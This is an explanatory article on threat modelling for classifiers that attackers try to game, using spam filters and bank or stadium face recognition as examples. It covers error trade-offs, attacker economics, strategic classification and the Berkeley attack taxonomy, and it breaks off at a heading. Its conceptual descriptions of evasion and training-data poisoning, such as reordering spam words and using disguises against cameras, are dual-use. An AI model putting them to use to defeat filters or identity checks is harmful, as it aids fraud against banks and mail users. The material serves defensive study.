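# Threat modelling for classifiers that people try to game: spam filters and face recognition

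## What it means to game a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. Spam filters sort email into wanted and unwanted, and face recognition systems sort pairs of photographs into same person and different people. People game a classifier by arranging its inputs, or the data it learns from, so that it makes an error they want. Threat modelling means working out in advance who would do that and how.

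A spammer sends an advertisement for cheap pills to an office worker whose employer runs SpamAssassin, a spam filter. The program has a large set of rules, each worth some number of points, and adds up the points for every rule the message matches. According to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, it marks the message as spam if the total reaches a required score, which is 5.0 by default. If the advertisement scores 6.2, the mail server puts it in the junk folder. The spammer earns nothing from a message nobody reads, and so wants the advertisement to score below 5.0.

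Suppose a man is opening a bank account on his phone. The app has him photograph a passport and then his own face, and software scores how similar the two faces are. The bank requires a score of at least 0.60 on its supplier's scale. The passport's owner might score 0.80 and get the account. A thief with the same passport might score 0.20, which gives him a strong reason to look for a way to raise his score by 0.40.

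### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Both scores depend on training data, a large collection of examples labelled by people. They mark messages as spam or ham (legitimate email), and photographs with the identity of the person shown. A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program until its output is close to the labels. In SpamAssassin, people write the rules and a learning algorithm sets the points. Developers then check the result on a test set, which they keep separate from the training data. As Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) explain in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, the test is meant to measure how well the program handles examples that were not in its training data.

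A spam filter makes a false positive when it marks a legitimate message, called ham, as spam, and a false negative when it lets a spam message through. The SpamAssassin project measures these errors by running the filter on hand-sorted mail, then dividing the false positives by the number of ham messages and the false negatives by the number of spam messages. In the example from SpamAssassin's *FP%/FN% Percentages*, a filter that blocks 2 of 1,500 ham messages and misses 30 of 1,000 spam messages has a false positive rate of 0.13% and a false negative rate of 3%.

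A filter's operator can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold. *On the effects of lowering your SpamAssassin threshold* (2008), by the SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason on jmason.ie, gives counts and percentages from one release's tests. These imply that the tests used roughly 68,000 ham and 120,000 spam messages.

| Threshold | Ham blocked (false positives) | Spam let through (false negatives) |
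|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 290 (0.43%) | 313 (0.26%) |
| 4.0 | 104 (0.15%) | 1,084 (0.91%) |
| 4.5 | 68 (0.10%) | 1,345 (1.13%) |

Lowering the threshold from 4.5 to 4.0 stops another 261 spam messages and blocks another 36 ham messages, a ratio of about seven to one. Lowering it again to 3.0 stops 771 more spam messages and blocks 186 more ham messages, about four to one, so the stricter the filter gets, the more ham it blocks for each extra spam message it stops. At the default of 5.0, the filter blocked 0.06% of ham and missed 1.49% of spam. The developers wanted that imbalance because they consider false positives "much more dangerous than missed spams", as Mason put it on jmason.ie. A blocked job offer may be lost for good, whereas a missed advertisement wastes only a few seconds. The current SpamAssassin manual calls even 5.0 "quite aggressive" and advises internet providers to choose something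 like 8.0 or 10.0.

An error rate also depends on the mail and the settings behind it, so a filter's accuracy means little when quoted without its settings. In SpamAssassin's published tests of version 4.0.2 (*stats-set1*), the filter at the same threshold of 5.0 blocked 2.8% of ham messages (5,699 of 206,953) and missed 13.9% of spam messages (58,060 of 417,689). Mason's figures included the component that learns from each site's own mail. The 4.0.2 tests ran without it and used a different collection of mail, so the gap between the two sets of results does not show that the filter got worse.

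Face recognition has the same two errors. The *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a false positive as an incorrect association of two people and a false negative as a failure to associate two images of one person. Raising the threshold drives false positives towards zero and false negatives towards 100%, at which point the system rejects everyone, including account owners. The word "positive" can mislead because a positive result stops the message in a spam filter but opens the account at the bank. The pill seller therefore wants a false negative, and the passport thief wants a false positive.

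### How a message reaches the inbox

Large mail services combine a content score with other evidence. When a message arrives, the receiving server checks the sender, mainly using three standards. With SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that ties the message to a domain. DMARC links those results to the address the recipient sees in the "From" line, and lets the domain's owner tell other servers what to do with mail that fails. Google requires all three from anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, and its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* announced tougher enforcement from November 2025, including outright rejection. The checks establish where a message came from but not whether anyone wants it, so a spammer who registers a domain and sets it up properly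 can pass them all.

The filter then scores the message's content (a later section explains how it weighs words). Microsoft 365, the company's email and office service, converts the result into a "spam confidence level". According to Microsoft's *Spam confidence level (SCL) in EOP*, a message at 0 or 1 goes to the inbox, 5 or 6 means spam, and 7 to 9 means high-confidence spam. The default policy sends both kinds of spam to the junk folder, while the strictest preset quarantines them. A level of −1 marks mail that skipped the filter, for instance because the recipient had listed the sender as safe. An attacker who can pose as a listed sender can therefore avoid being scored, and Microsoft warns administrators that their lists of allowed senders create a high risk of letting attackers' mail in.

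Recipients also influence spam filtering. Neil Kumaran, a product manager for Gmail security, explained in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (2022), a post for bulk senders, that the filters use IP addresses, domains and sender authentication, and learn each time a user marks a message as spam or signals that a sender is welcome. Anyone with an account can give this feedback, including spammers. Google also tells bulk senders to keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.1%, and never to let it reach 0.3%.

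### How a system checks a face

At the bank, the phone's camera captures an image and software finds the face in it. A liveness check then tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, rather than a photograph or a screen. Next, a neural network turns the face into a list of numbers, typically a few hundred of them. Its developers have trained it to produce lists that are close together for pictures of the same person and far apart for pictures of different people. The system compares the new list with a stored one, here derived from the passport photograph, and the similarity score measures how close they are. The liveness check and the face comparison are separate decisions with separate thresholds, and a thief has to get past both.

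The bank's check is a one-to-one comparison, or verification, which tests whether someone is the person in the passport. A camera over a stadium entrance might instead run a one-to-many search, comparing each visitor with everyone on a watchlist of banned people. The same false match rate produces many more errors in a search. The trade publication Biometric Update reported in 2023 that NIST's draft identity guidelines would require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. At the stricter rate, one stranger in 10,000 would pass verification as the passport's owner. But with 1,000 names on the watchlist, the system makes 1,000 comparisons for every visitor. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match per visitor is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so a crowd of 50,000 innocent people would set off about 4,800 false alarms.

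Operators of large searches therefore need a much stricter threshold, and so miss more of the people they are looking for. This is why NIST (2021) treats the error rates of a search as depending on both the threshold and the number of people in the database. NIST also tests searches with the threshold at zero, which it calls investigation. The system then returns a list of the most likely candidates, whatever their scores, and a person has to judge them.

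The error an attacker wants from a face recognition system depends on what a match leads to. A banned fan at the stadium wants the system to miss him, which is a false negative. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) examined one-to-many searches in airports, where a match can let a traveller through. An intruder at such a gate would want a false positive.

### Why ordinary accuracy does not carry over to attackers

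Kumaran reported that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure is an average over the mail Gmail happened to receive. Test results have the same limit, since they predict future performance only if future inputs resemble the test set. Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks on machine learning to someone deliberately breaking that condition.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes two ways to game a classifier. Attackers can send unusual inputs of a kind that was rare in the test set, or they can search for a single input that the classifier gets wrong and send it repeatedly. SpamAssassin, for example, misses 1.49% of spam, or about one message in 67. If a spammer writes 67 versions of his advertisement and each has that chance of getting through, the odds that at least one will are about 63%. He then sends the successful version to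 a million addresses behind the same filter. Until somebody updates the filter, its miss rate on his campaign is 100%, even though the published 1.49% was accurate. Malware senders also keep changing their material. Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next, so a test set quickly goes out of date.

Even a classifier with a perfect record can fail on unusual inputs. Accuracy is an average over the inputs that normally occur, and Papernot and colleagues point out that a program could be 100% accurate while misclassifying any number of inputs that normally never occur. Honest customers do not hold a printed photograph of someone else up to the camera, so testing face recognition only on their selfies does not show how it will respond to a thief who does.

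Standards for face and fingerprint systems already distinguish ordinary false accepts from deliberate attacks. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, has its laboratories measure ordinary false accepts, and its *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) has a separate measure for attacks with fakes, the "impostor attack presentation accept rate". FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) calls the ordinary case a "zero-effort impostor attempt", a term adopted in 2017 according to its revision log. In such an attempt, one person's face is compared with another person's record, with no attempt at imitation. The rate of 1 in 10,000 is a zero-effort rate, which covers a thief who shows his own face.

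The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. A low spam score is good evidence that a message is legitimate only while senders are not writing messages to get low scores. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) applies the law to classifiers of every kind, including hand-written ones.

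### What a threat model is for

If a classifier's accuracy depends on who sends the inputs, its defender has to decide which senders to plan for. A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do, and which attacks follow from this. Papernot and colleagues measure the security of any system against such an account, so calling a system "secure" has no definite meaning unless the attacker is specified.

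A threat model starts with who gains from an error, because the gain determines which errors matter. Goodfellow observes that an intruder trying to enter a guarded building needs the face recognition system to mistake him for a particular person who has access, not just to get his identity wrong. A spammer only needs the filter to give his message any label except spam. Many errors that annoy the defender don't help an attacker, so nobody will put effort into causing them.

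The next step is to work out what these people know about the system, which parts of the input they control, and what they have to leave intact, such as the advertisement in a spam email. Their motives and abilities together can be used to estimate which attack they would choose, and it is often a simple one. Researchers had shown that carefully altered stop signs could fool image classifiers, and many papers cited self-driving car crashes as the danger. Gilmer and colleagues replied that a person who wanted such a crash could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

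To choose a defence, the defender needs the threat model to estimate, or at least guess, how common attacks will be and how much harm each kind of error does. Goodfellow compared an ordinary image classifier with one that its developers had hardened against attack. The hardened version did worse on normal pictures. If all errors were counted as equally harmful, it was the better choice only when attacks made up more than about 7.1% of the inputs. A bank and a holiday photo app could run the same face-matching software and reasonably make different choices, because they may expect different shares of attacks and because a fraudulent account does far more harm than a mislabelled photo.

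The outcome also depends heavily on whether the attacker or the defender moves last. Goodfellow thinks a defender who can collect the attacks and retrain on them usually wins, while one who must commit to a classifier before attackers adapt to it has an extremely difficult task. Spam filtering alternates between the two positions, as spammers disguise their messages to get past each new filter and defenders then retrain on those messages. The passport thief may need to succeed only once, because he already has the account by the time the bank learns from his attempt.

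## Finding who gains from each kind of error

The pill seller and the passport thief come to mind quickly, because each wants the very error that the classifier's developers set out to prevent. Other people profit from errors that the developers may never have thought about. A defender can find them by working through the possible errors in order:

1. List every decision that depends on the classifier's output.
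2. For each decision, write down the error in each direction.
3. For each error, ask who would be better off, by how much, how often they could try, and what would happen if someone caught them.

The list should contain decisions rather than labels, because one label can have several consequences. The bank might use its face check both to open accounts and to let existing customers reset their passwords. A thief who is falsely matched during a password reset could get a customer's savings, whereas one who is falsely matched when opening an account gets only an empty account.

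For the spam filter and the opening of bank accounts, the answers might look like this:

| Error | Who gains | What they gain | How often they can try | If someone catches them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter delivers spam | A pill seller | Profit on each sale | Millions of times | Mail services block his servers, and he rents others |
| Filter blocks a genuine message | A company bidding against the sender | Perhaps a contract | A few times before the deadline | Disqualification, possibly a lawsuit |
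| Bank accepts a stranger's face | A thief with a stolen passport | Whatever he can borrow or move through the account | Once or twice per passport | The bank closes the account and may call the police |
| Bank rejects the passport's owner | Hardly anyone | | | |

Defenders tend to overlook attackers such as a rival bidder. Two companies want the same contract and email their offers to the buyer. If the buyer's filter puts one offer in the junk folder, the other company may win. A filter that blocks 0.06% of ham more or less at random is no use to the bidder, who needs it to block one particular message. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call this a targeted attack, and give the similar example of a merchant who wants a security system to block a competitor's customers as intruders. They also tried to make a real spam filter block chosen messages,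 an experiment covered later with the poisoning attacks.

Some people gain from an error only indirectly. The banned football fan gains nothing from one false alarm about an innocent visitor, but he might gain from hundreds of them if the guards stop responding to the camera. Barreno and colleagues note that users who keep seeing a system fail may lose confidence in it and abandon it.

The last row of the table is nearly empty because few people want genuine customers to be rejected, so ordinary testing can deal with that error. Whole systems can be left out of the threat model for the same reason. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) points out that an internal model that never deals with customers is a less likely target for evasion than a fraud detector that does.

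The defender's loss needs its own estimate, since it can differ greatly from the attacker's gain and from the loss caused by an ordinary mistake. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved in error. An ordinary borrower may return the money, or a court can order repayment. An attacker may already have sent it to a country that will not cooperate, so the same error can cost the lender many times as much.

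### Four kinds of party

An outsider who attacks for profit, such as the pill seller, targets whichever filter or bank offers the best return and moves on when that return falls.

The person being classified wants a better result for himself. A loan applicant has only one credit record and a banned fan has only one face, so neither can make ten million attempts as a spammer can, but the result matters much more to them than a single email does to a spammer. They may also deserve the result they want, which a thief never does.

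An insider works for the operator or one of its suppliers, and may not need to fool the classifier. A mail administrator can add a spammer to the list of allowed senders, and a bank employee might replace a stored photograph. Figures for this kind of gaming are scarce, but some exist for data breaches, a related crime. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, attributes 12% of them to insiders, including those who made honest mistakes. Verizon warns that a malicious employee can occasionally do more damage than an outside attacker. Insiders may also act on other people's behalf. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a case from Colombia in which local officials learned the eligibility rule for a government programme. The manipulation that followed came to the equivalent of 7% of the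 national health and social security budget.

An accomplice helps the attacker willingly, and this can change which attacks are possible. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid for it. A classifier compares the stream with the original broadcast so that the site can shut down copies. The pirate can evade it by cropping the picture, surrounding it with a large background, or filming a television screen. The changes are obvious, but the viewers are watching for free and don't mind as long as they can follow the fight.

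Gilmer and colleagues contrast the pirate with someone who tries to get compromising pictures of a victim past a social network's filter. The people who see those pictures are neither helping him nor trying to stop him, and he fails unless they can recognise the victim. A defender who assumes that attackers must keep their changes subtle would miss most of what the pirate does. Defenders also get fewer warnings when an attacker has accomplices, since a man who sells his passport to somebody who looks like him won't report it stolen.

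### Gaming within the rules

Strategic classification is the study of people who alter themselves or their records to get a better result from a classifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. A school could use the number of books to choose its pupils, but parents who heard about the rule could fill the attic with unread books.

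In their model, the school moves first and publishes its classifier. Each applicant then sees it and decides whether to change their features. An applicant with features *x* picks the features *y* that maximise *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*), where *f*(*y*) is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of getting from *x* to *y*. Going from rejection to acceptance raises *f* by 2, so a rejected applicant changes only if *c*(*x*, *y*) is less than 2 for some acceptable *y*.

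Suppose that a place at the school is worth $1,000 to every family and that books cost $10 each. The school wants children from homes that had more than 150 books before anyone heard of the rule. If it requires 150 books, a family with 60 can buy another 90 for $900 and get in. If it requires 250 instead, a family with 140 would have to spend $1,100, which is more than the place is worth, so it gives up. A family with 160 spends $900 and is admitted. The school gets exactly the families it wanted, even though everyone knows the rule.

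Hardt and colleagues prove that a learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal bar of this kind from labelled examples if the cost of a change depends only on what the old and new features are each worth, as it does with books. With arbitrary costs, even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable in general.

The family with 160 books already deserved its place but still had to spend $900. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average of such costs across everyone who deserves acceptance. Their example is American credit scoring, where people who would repay a loan anyway open extra credit lines to raise their scores. They prove, for a broad class of costs, that the social burden rises whenever an institution becomes more accurate by raising its bar against gaming. The burden can also fall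 more heavily on disadvantaged groups.

Strategic classification, unlike fraud, doesn't require anyone to lie. Hardt and colleagues define gaming as the use of methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but give an unintended advantage. The parents do own the books, whereas the thief is not the man in the passport. Some cases are harder to classify. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which a census asked about flat-screen televisions and people then under-reported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, in order to look poorer. A household would be gaming the question if it sold its television, but giving a false answer if it hid it.

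A defender can deter a fraudster by threatening prosecution, but he can only respond to a parent who buys books to game college admissions by changing the rule or making it harder to game. The two sides also aren't always opponents, since a good student and a good college both benefit when the student gets in. The same mathematics applies to attackers. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and defined a spammer's cost as the revenue he would lose by altering a message. Removing a link to malware, for example, would lose him a lot of revenue because the message is pointless without it. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of the costs was imperfect.

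In a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues measured how hard it was for people to change different phone habits. Their app recorded phone use, much as some digital lenders do. The researchers first paid participants to change particular habits and measured how much each one changed. Text messages were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communication was easier than incoming. They then offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. When participants learned how the app classified them, the accuracy of standard models fell by 23% on average. The accuracy of a model that allowed for how hard each habit was to change fell by only about 8%.

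People do not respond to classifiers as precisely as the theory assumes. User studies in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) support the idea that people misjudge how much weight a classifier gives to each feature, and so put too much effort into some and too little into others. The paper's analysis shows that this can leave the institution worse off than perfectly rational gaming would. According to *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people still try to game a classifier that is kept secret, but they have to guess what will help.

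### When an attack pays

Outsiders who want money are the easiest party to predict, because they stop when attacks lose money. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, uses this to criticise the traditional advice that a system must block every possible attack. With two billion people online, even two million attackers would be outnumbered a thousand to one, so there cannot be a determined attacker for each person. Most people neglect some precaution and come to no harm, and Herley argues that this is because attacking them would cost more than it brought in.

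An attacker makes *N* attempts, each with probability *p* of success, and every success is worth *v*. Each attempt costs *c*, and there is a fixed cost *F* for things like equipment and software. The attack pays when

*Npv* > *Nc* + *F*.

Herley stresses that the gain must be an average over all attempts, including failures, and that the costs must include finding victims and turning access into money. Turning access into money is often the hardest step. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so password thieves need "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. The value *v* of a stolen bank password is therefore far below the account's balance.

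An attack that works in one case can still be unprofitable at scale. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a password from the name of the victim's dog. This may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost much more than the information is worth.

The figures in the next two examples are invented. A spammer sends 10 million messages at $0.00001 each, which comes to $100, and spends another $500 on setting up. Each sale earns him $50. He needs 600 ÷ 50 = 12 sales to break even, or about one for every 830,000 messages. (What real spammers earn is a matter for a later section.)

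A group of thieves tries to open 50 bank accounts in other people's names. Each attempt costs $20, mainly for stolen documents, and the equipment costs $2,000, so they spend $3,000 in all. If each account is worth $500 to them, they need six successes, or 12% of their attempts, to break even. The spammer can therefore still profit at a much higher failure rate than the thieves can.

### What better detection does

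Suppose both attacks start at twice their break-even rate or a little less, and the defenders then halve the attackers' chance of success. For the spam filter, this could mean catching 99% of spam instead of 98%. The attackers might respond by trying twice as often.

| | Successes | Income | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam: 10 million messages | 24 | $1,200 | $600 | $600 |
| Filter halves the success rate | 12 | $600 | $600 | $0 |
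| Spammer sends 20 million | 24 | $1,200 | $700 | $500 |
| False accounts: 50 attempts | 10 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Bank halves the success rate | 5 | $2,500 | $3,000 | −$500 |
| Thieves make 100 attempts | 10 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

The spammer recovers nearly all of his profit by spending an extra $100. The thieves recover only half of theirs, and have to find another 50 sets of documents without the bank noticing a pattern. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. Spam is scalable in this sense, unlike any attack that takes effort for each target.

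The condition can be rearranged as *N*(*pv* − *c*) > *F*. If *pv* is less than *c*, the attacker loses money on average with each attempt, so making more attempts can't help. This happens to the spammer when fewer than one message in 5 million leads to a sale, a twelfth of his starting rate. It happens to the thieves when their success rate falls below 4%, a fifth of their starting rate. Their attack becomes impractical before that, because at 5% they would make an average of $5 per attempt and need 400 attempts just to pay for the equipment.

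A defender can also raise *c*. Herley mentions an old proposal to charge senders a small fee for each email. At one cent a message, the spammer's 10 million messages would cost $100,000, and he would need 2,010 sales instead of 12. The risk of arrest has a similar effect on the thieves. If they would pay $5,000 to avoid an arrest, a 1% chance of arrest per attempt adds $50 to the cost of each attempt and raises the break-even point from six successes to 11. They would then lose money even at their original success rate of 20%.

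Attackers who put effort into each target have their own classification problem, because they also have to choose targets well. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* uses "false positive" to mean a person they attack without getting anything. Herley calculates that if one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else. Few signs are that informative, so the attacker never contacts most of the people he could have robbed.

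### Guesses, and motives without a price

The values of *v* and *p* are usually guesses, because attackers don't publish their finances and defenders see mainly the attempts that failed. According to Herley, some widely quoted estimates of losses to cybercrime are wrong by orders of magnitude. It is therefore safer to try a range of values. If a sale earns the spammer $5 instead of $50, he needs 120 sales, which is still only one for every 83,000 messages. If an account is worth $250 to the thieves instead of $500, they need to succeed in 24% of their attempts. If a conclusion changes within the plausible range, that is a reason to collect better data before relying on it.

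People who act out of spite, political conviction or curiosity do not fit the condition, because what they want can't be measured in money. How common they are depends on the target. In Verizon's figures, 98% of breaches at financial and insurance companies had a financial motive. In education it was 78%, with espionage behind 21% and ideology behind 2%. Herley gives the example of the journalist Matt Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped several of his devices. Honan lost no money directly, and Herley doubts that anyone could have made much from the attack. A defender who considered only profit would not have expected it.

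For these people, estimating a budget makes more sense than estimating a value. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a prankster wants to embarrass the bank by opening one false account and is willing to spend $3,000. At the thieves' prices, this buys the equipment and 50 attempts. If the bank has cut the success rate to 5%, the thieves would expect to lose $1,750 on them and would probably give up. The prankster needs only one success, and if the attempts are independent, his chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

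## Describing what an attacker knows, controls and must preserve

The prankster can reach 92% only if he can show the app anything he likes without a bank employee looking at it, and can make 50 attempts before the bank notices. A threat model should state assumptions like these, because changing one can make an attack impossible or trivial.

### The Berkeley taxonomy

Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, sort attacks on learning systems along three axes. *Influence* separates attackers who can affect the training data from those who can only send inputs to a trained classifier. *Security violation* separates integrity attacks, which get harmful inputs accepted, from availability attacks, which get legitimate inputs blocked. *Specificity* separates attacks on one chosen input from attacks on a broad class of inputs. The axes are independent, which gives eight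 combinations.

| Influence | Specificity | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: ham gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | One message | A spammer sends harmless messages containing the words of an advertisement he is planning, so that the filter learns to accept it | A bidder sends spam containing words he expects in his rival's offer, so that the filter learns to block it |
| Training data | Many messages | He prepares the filter for a campaign with many versions, any of which would do | Someone sends spam full of everyday words, so that the filter starts blocking ordinary mail |
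| Inputs only | One message or inbox | A spammer rewords a particular advertisement until it gets through | A spammer puts one person's address in the "From" line of his campaign, and bounced messages and complaints bury her real mail |
| Inputs only | Many messages or inboxes | He tries different advertisements and sends whichever get through | He does the same to any of several inboxes at a company |

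The table's top left-hand example attacks a filter that uses which words a message contains but ignores their order. Barreno and colleagues turn the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" into "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both use the same nine words, but the second could pass for friendly advice. If the filter learns that the advice is ham, it becomes more likely to accept the sales pitch. The spammer has to get the filter to train on his harmless messages before the campaign starts. The attack works less well with words like "Viagra", which the filter already treats as strong signs of spam.

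The flooded inbox fits the scheme less well, because the bounced messages aren't spam and the filter makes no mistake about them. Barreno and colleagues say that such attacks on the learning part of a system are uncommon. They suspect that people who want to disrupt a service but cannot influence its training data have easier ways to do it. They mention sending many messages containing images, which some filters take much longer to analyse than text, until the backlog delays legitimate mail.

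Two of the Berkeley group's terms can cause confusion. The group always uses "positive" for an input that the system flags as hostile, so in its terms the passport thief exploits a false negative. It calls an attack "targeted" when the attacker cares about a particular input, whereas Gilmer and colleagues use the word when the attacker needs a particular wrong label, as when an intruder has to pass for one specific employee.

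The axes also determine which errors do the most harm. Let *x* be a message, *y* its true label and *f*(*x*) the label that the filter gives it. The defender's total loss is the sum over all messages of *C*(*x*, *f*(*x*), *y*), the loss from each result. Against the pill seller, *C* is high whenever the filter labels spam as ham. Against the rival bidder, *C* is high only if the filter blocks one particular message.

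Influence over training is a matter of degree, so a threat model should state how much of the data an attacker can supply and whether he can choose its labels. Barreno and colleagues cite a theoretical result from Kearns and Li (1993). In general, an attacker who completely controls a fraction *ε*/(1 + *ε*) of the training examples can prevent a learner from reaching an error rate of *ε* or lower. For a target of 1%, that is one example in 101. This is a worst case, and a spammer has much less power if people carefully label the training messages by hand.

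### What the input must still do

The three axes don't cover what an attacker's input must look like. Gilmer and colleagues describe five possible rules for this, which differ in whether the attacker can choose the starting point and in what the finished input must preserve.

| Rule | Starting point | What the finished input must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | An input he did not choose | Look exactly like the original to a person | None that they found convincing |
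| Content-preserving change | An input he did not choose | Keep the original's content | The pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything | Look genuine to a person | A banned visitor walking past guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything | Carry certain content | Spam |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Nothing except cause the error | A stolen phone |

The pill seller can write a new advertisement from scratch or put it in a picture, because he doesn't have to stay close to an original message. Readers only need to be able to tell what he is selling and how to buy it. For malware, the only content constraint is that the program has to work, whether or not a human can read it.

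A thief alone with a stolen phone can show its camera anything, however strange it looks, but he must physically make or display it. Gilmer and colleagues treat this as a separate limit because it depends on his tools, not on what other people might notice.

In one example, a group of banned people wants to get any one member through a guarded entrance. Cameras compare every visitor with a watchlist. The guards don't know the banned people's faces, but they watch for odd behaviour and make sure that visitors' faces are visible. The group can therefore use any disguise on any member, as long as the result looks like a real person with a mostly uncovered face. If nobody guards the entrance, the attack becomes unconstrained. A defender can therefore rule out many attacks on a camera by posting someone next to it, without changing its software.

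The guards matter even more if the intruder has to pass for a particular person with permission to enter, because they might compare his face with the picture that the system has matched. Gilmer and colleagues think he would then prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise, which could fool both the guards and the software, to a pair of glasses that fools only the software. Similarly, if software alone checks the selfies sent to the bank, the passport thief can submit almost any image that gets past it, but if an employee reviews them, the images also have to look normal.

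In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make an altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. An attacker may well benefit from being subtle, since he can deny the attack more easily or continue it for longer. But if a subtle change fails, he can make a more obvious one or start from a different input.

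Most research on defences nevertheless assumed something close to this rule. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input *x* with the correct label *y*, and may add a small change *δ*. He looks for the change that maximises

*L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ < *ε*,

where *L* is a measure of how wrong the classifier is, ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change and *ε* is the largest size allowed. For a picture, the size might be the largest change to any one pixel. This is a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but can count as a large change.

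Gilmer and colleagues showed how much the choice of rule matters by attacking a classifier of handwritten digits. It had the best defence then known under the small-change rule, and many researchers had failed to break it. The team ignored the limit on size and altered only the background, so people could still read every digit, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line across each digit at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model and typically took six attempts to find an error. Reading digits is a toy problem, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a defence built for one rule will work under another.

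Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, nonetheless regards studying small changes as useful basic research into how neural networks fail. He and others proposed the rule as a simple, easily measured problem, hoping that its solutions would carry over to harder problems, but by 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, they did not seem to be doing so.

### Levels of knowledge

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data. He can calculate how each small change to an input would move the score, then make the changes that move it fastest. In a black-box attack, he can only submit inputs and look at the answers. NIST's catalogue *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) uses "gray-box" for everything in between, such as knowing a model's design but not the numbers it has learned. A spammer facing SpamAssassin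 is usually in this position, because its standard rules and scores are public but he cannot see what a particular site's filter has learned from its own mail.

Few real attackers have complete knowledge, but defenders still test against white-box attacks, which assume it, to find the worst case. Barreno and colleagues would rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate one. White-box tests can also expose poor experiments. An attacker with full knowledge could ignore most of it and carry out a black-box attack, so a defence should not hold up better against white-box attacks than against black-box ones. Gilmer and colleagues point to papers that report the opposite, and take it as a sign that the white-box attack they tested was too weak.

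### What an attacker learns from each attempt

Some black-box attackers see a score and others see only a label. Suppose the pill seller's advertisement scores 6.2 and a new subject line lowers the score to 5.6. If he can see the score, he knows that the change helped and can look for another like it. If he sees only the label, the message is marked as spam both times, so he can't tell that the change helped. He can instead start with a harmless message that the filter accepts and add parts of the advertisement until the filter labels it spam, but this usually takes more attempts. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.

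Whether an attacker can make 1,000 queries depends on the system. The phone thief sees at once whether the phone has unlocked, but if it demands a passcode after five failures, he has only five answers to learn from. At the invented price of $20 per attempt, the passport thief would have to spend $20,000 on 1,000 attempts for an account worth $500. If the bank shows the same error message whether he fails the liveness check or the face comparison, he may also learn very little from a refusal, but honest customers get less help too.

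The spammer can make millions of attempts but often learns nothing from them, because he can't tell a message in the junk folder from one that its reader ignored. Sales give him some feedback, but slowly. At the invented starting rate of 24 sales per 10 million messages, a million copies of a successful advertisement would bring in 2.4 sales on average. If sales are independent, there is still a 9% chance of none at all, so if he saw no sales he couldn't be sure that the filter had blocked the advertisement. He could open an account with the same mail service and send himself a copy, but a filter that learns from each user's mail might treat other people's copies differently.

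Attackers can also train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it and try those inputs on the real system. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between categories. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers used a substitute to evade the email protection of Proofpoint, a security company, in a demonstration that did not lead to attacks by criminals. Limiting what attackers can learn from a system therefore slows them down but doesn't guarantee that they will fail.

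### Who moves first

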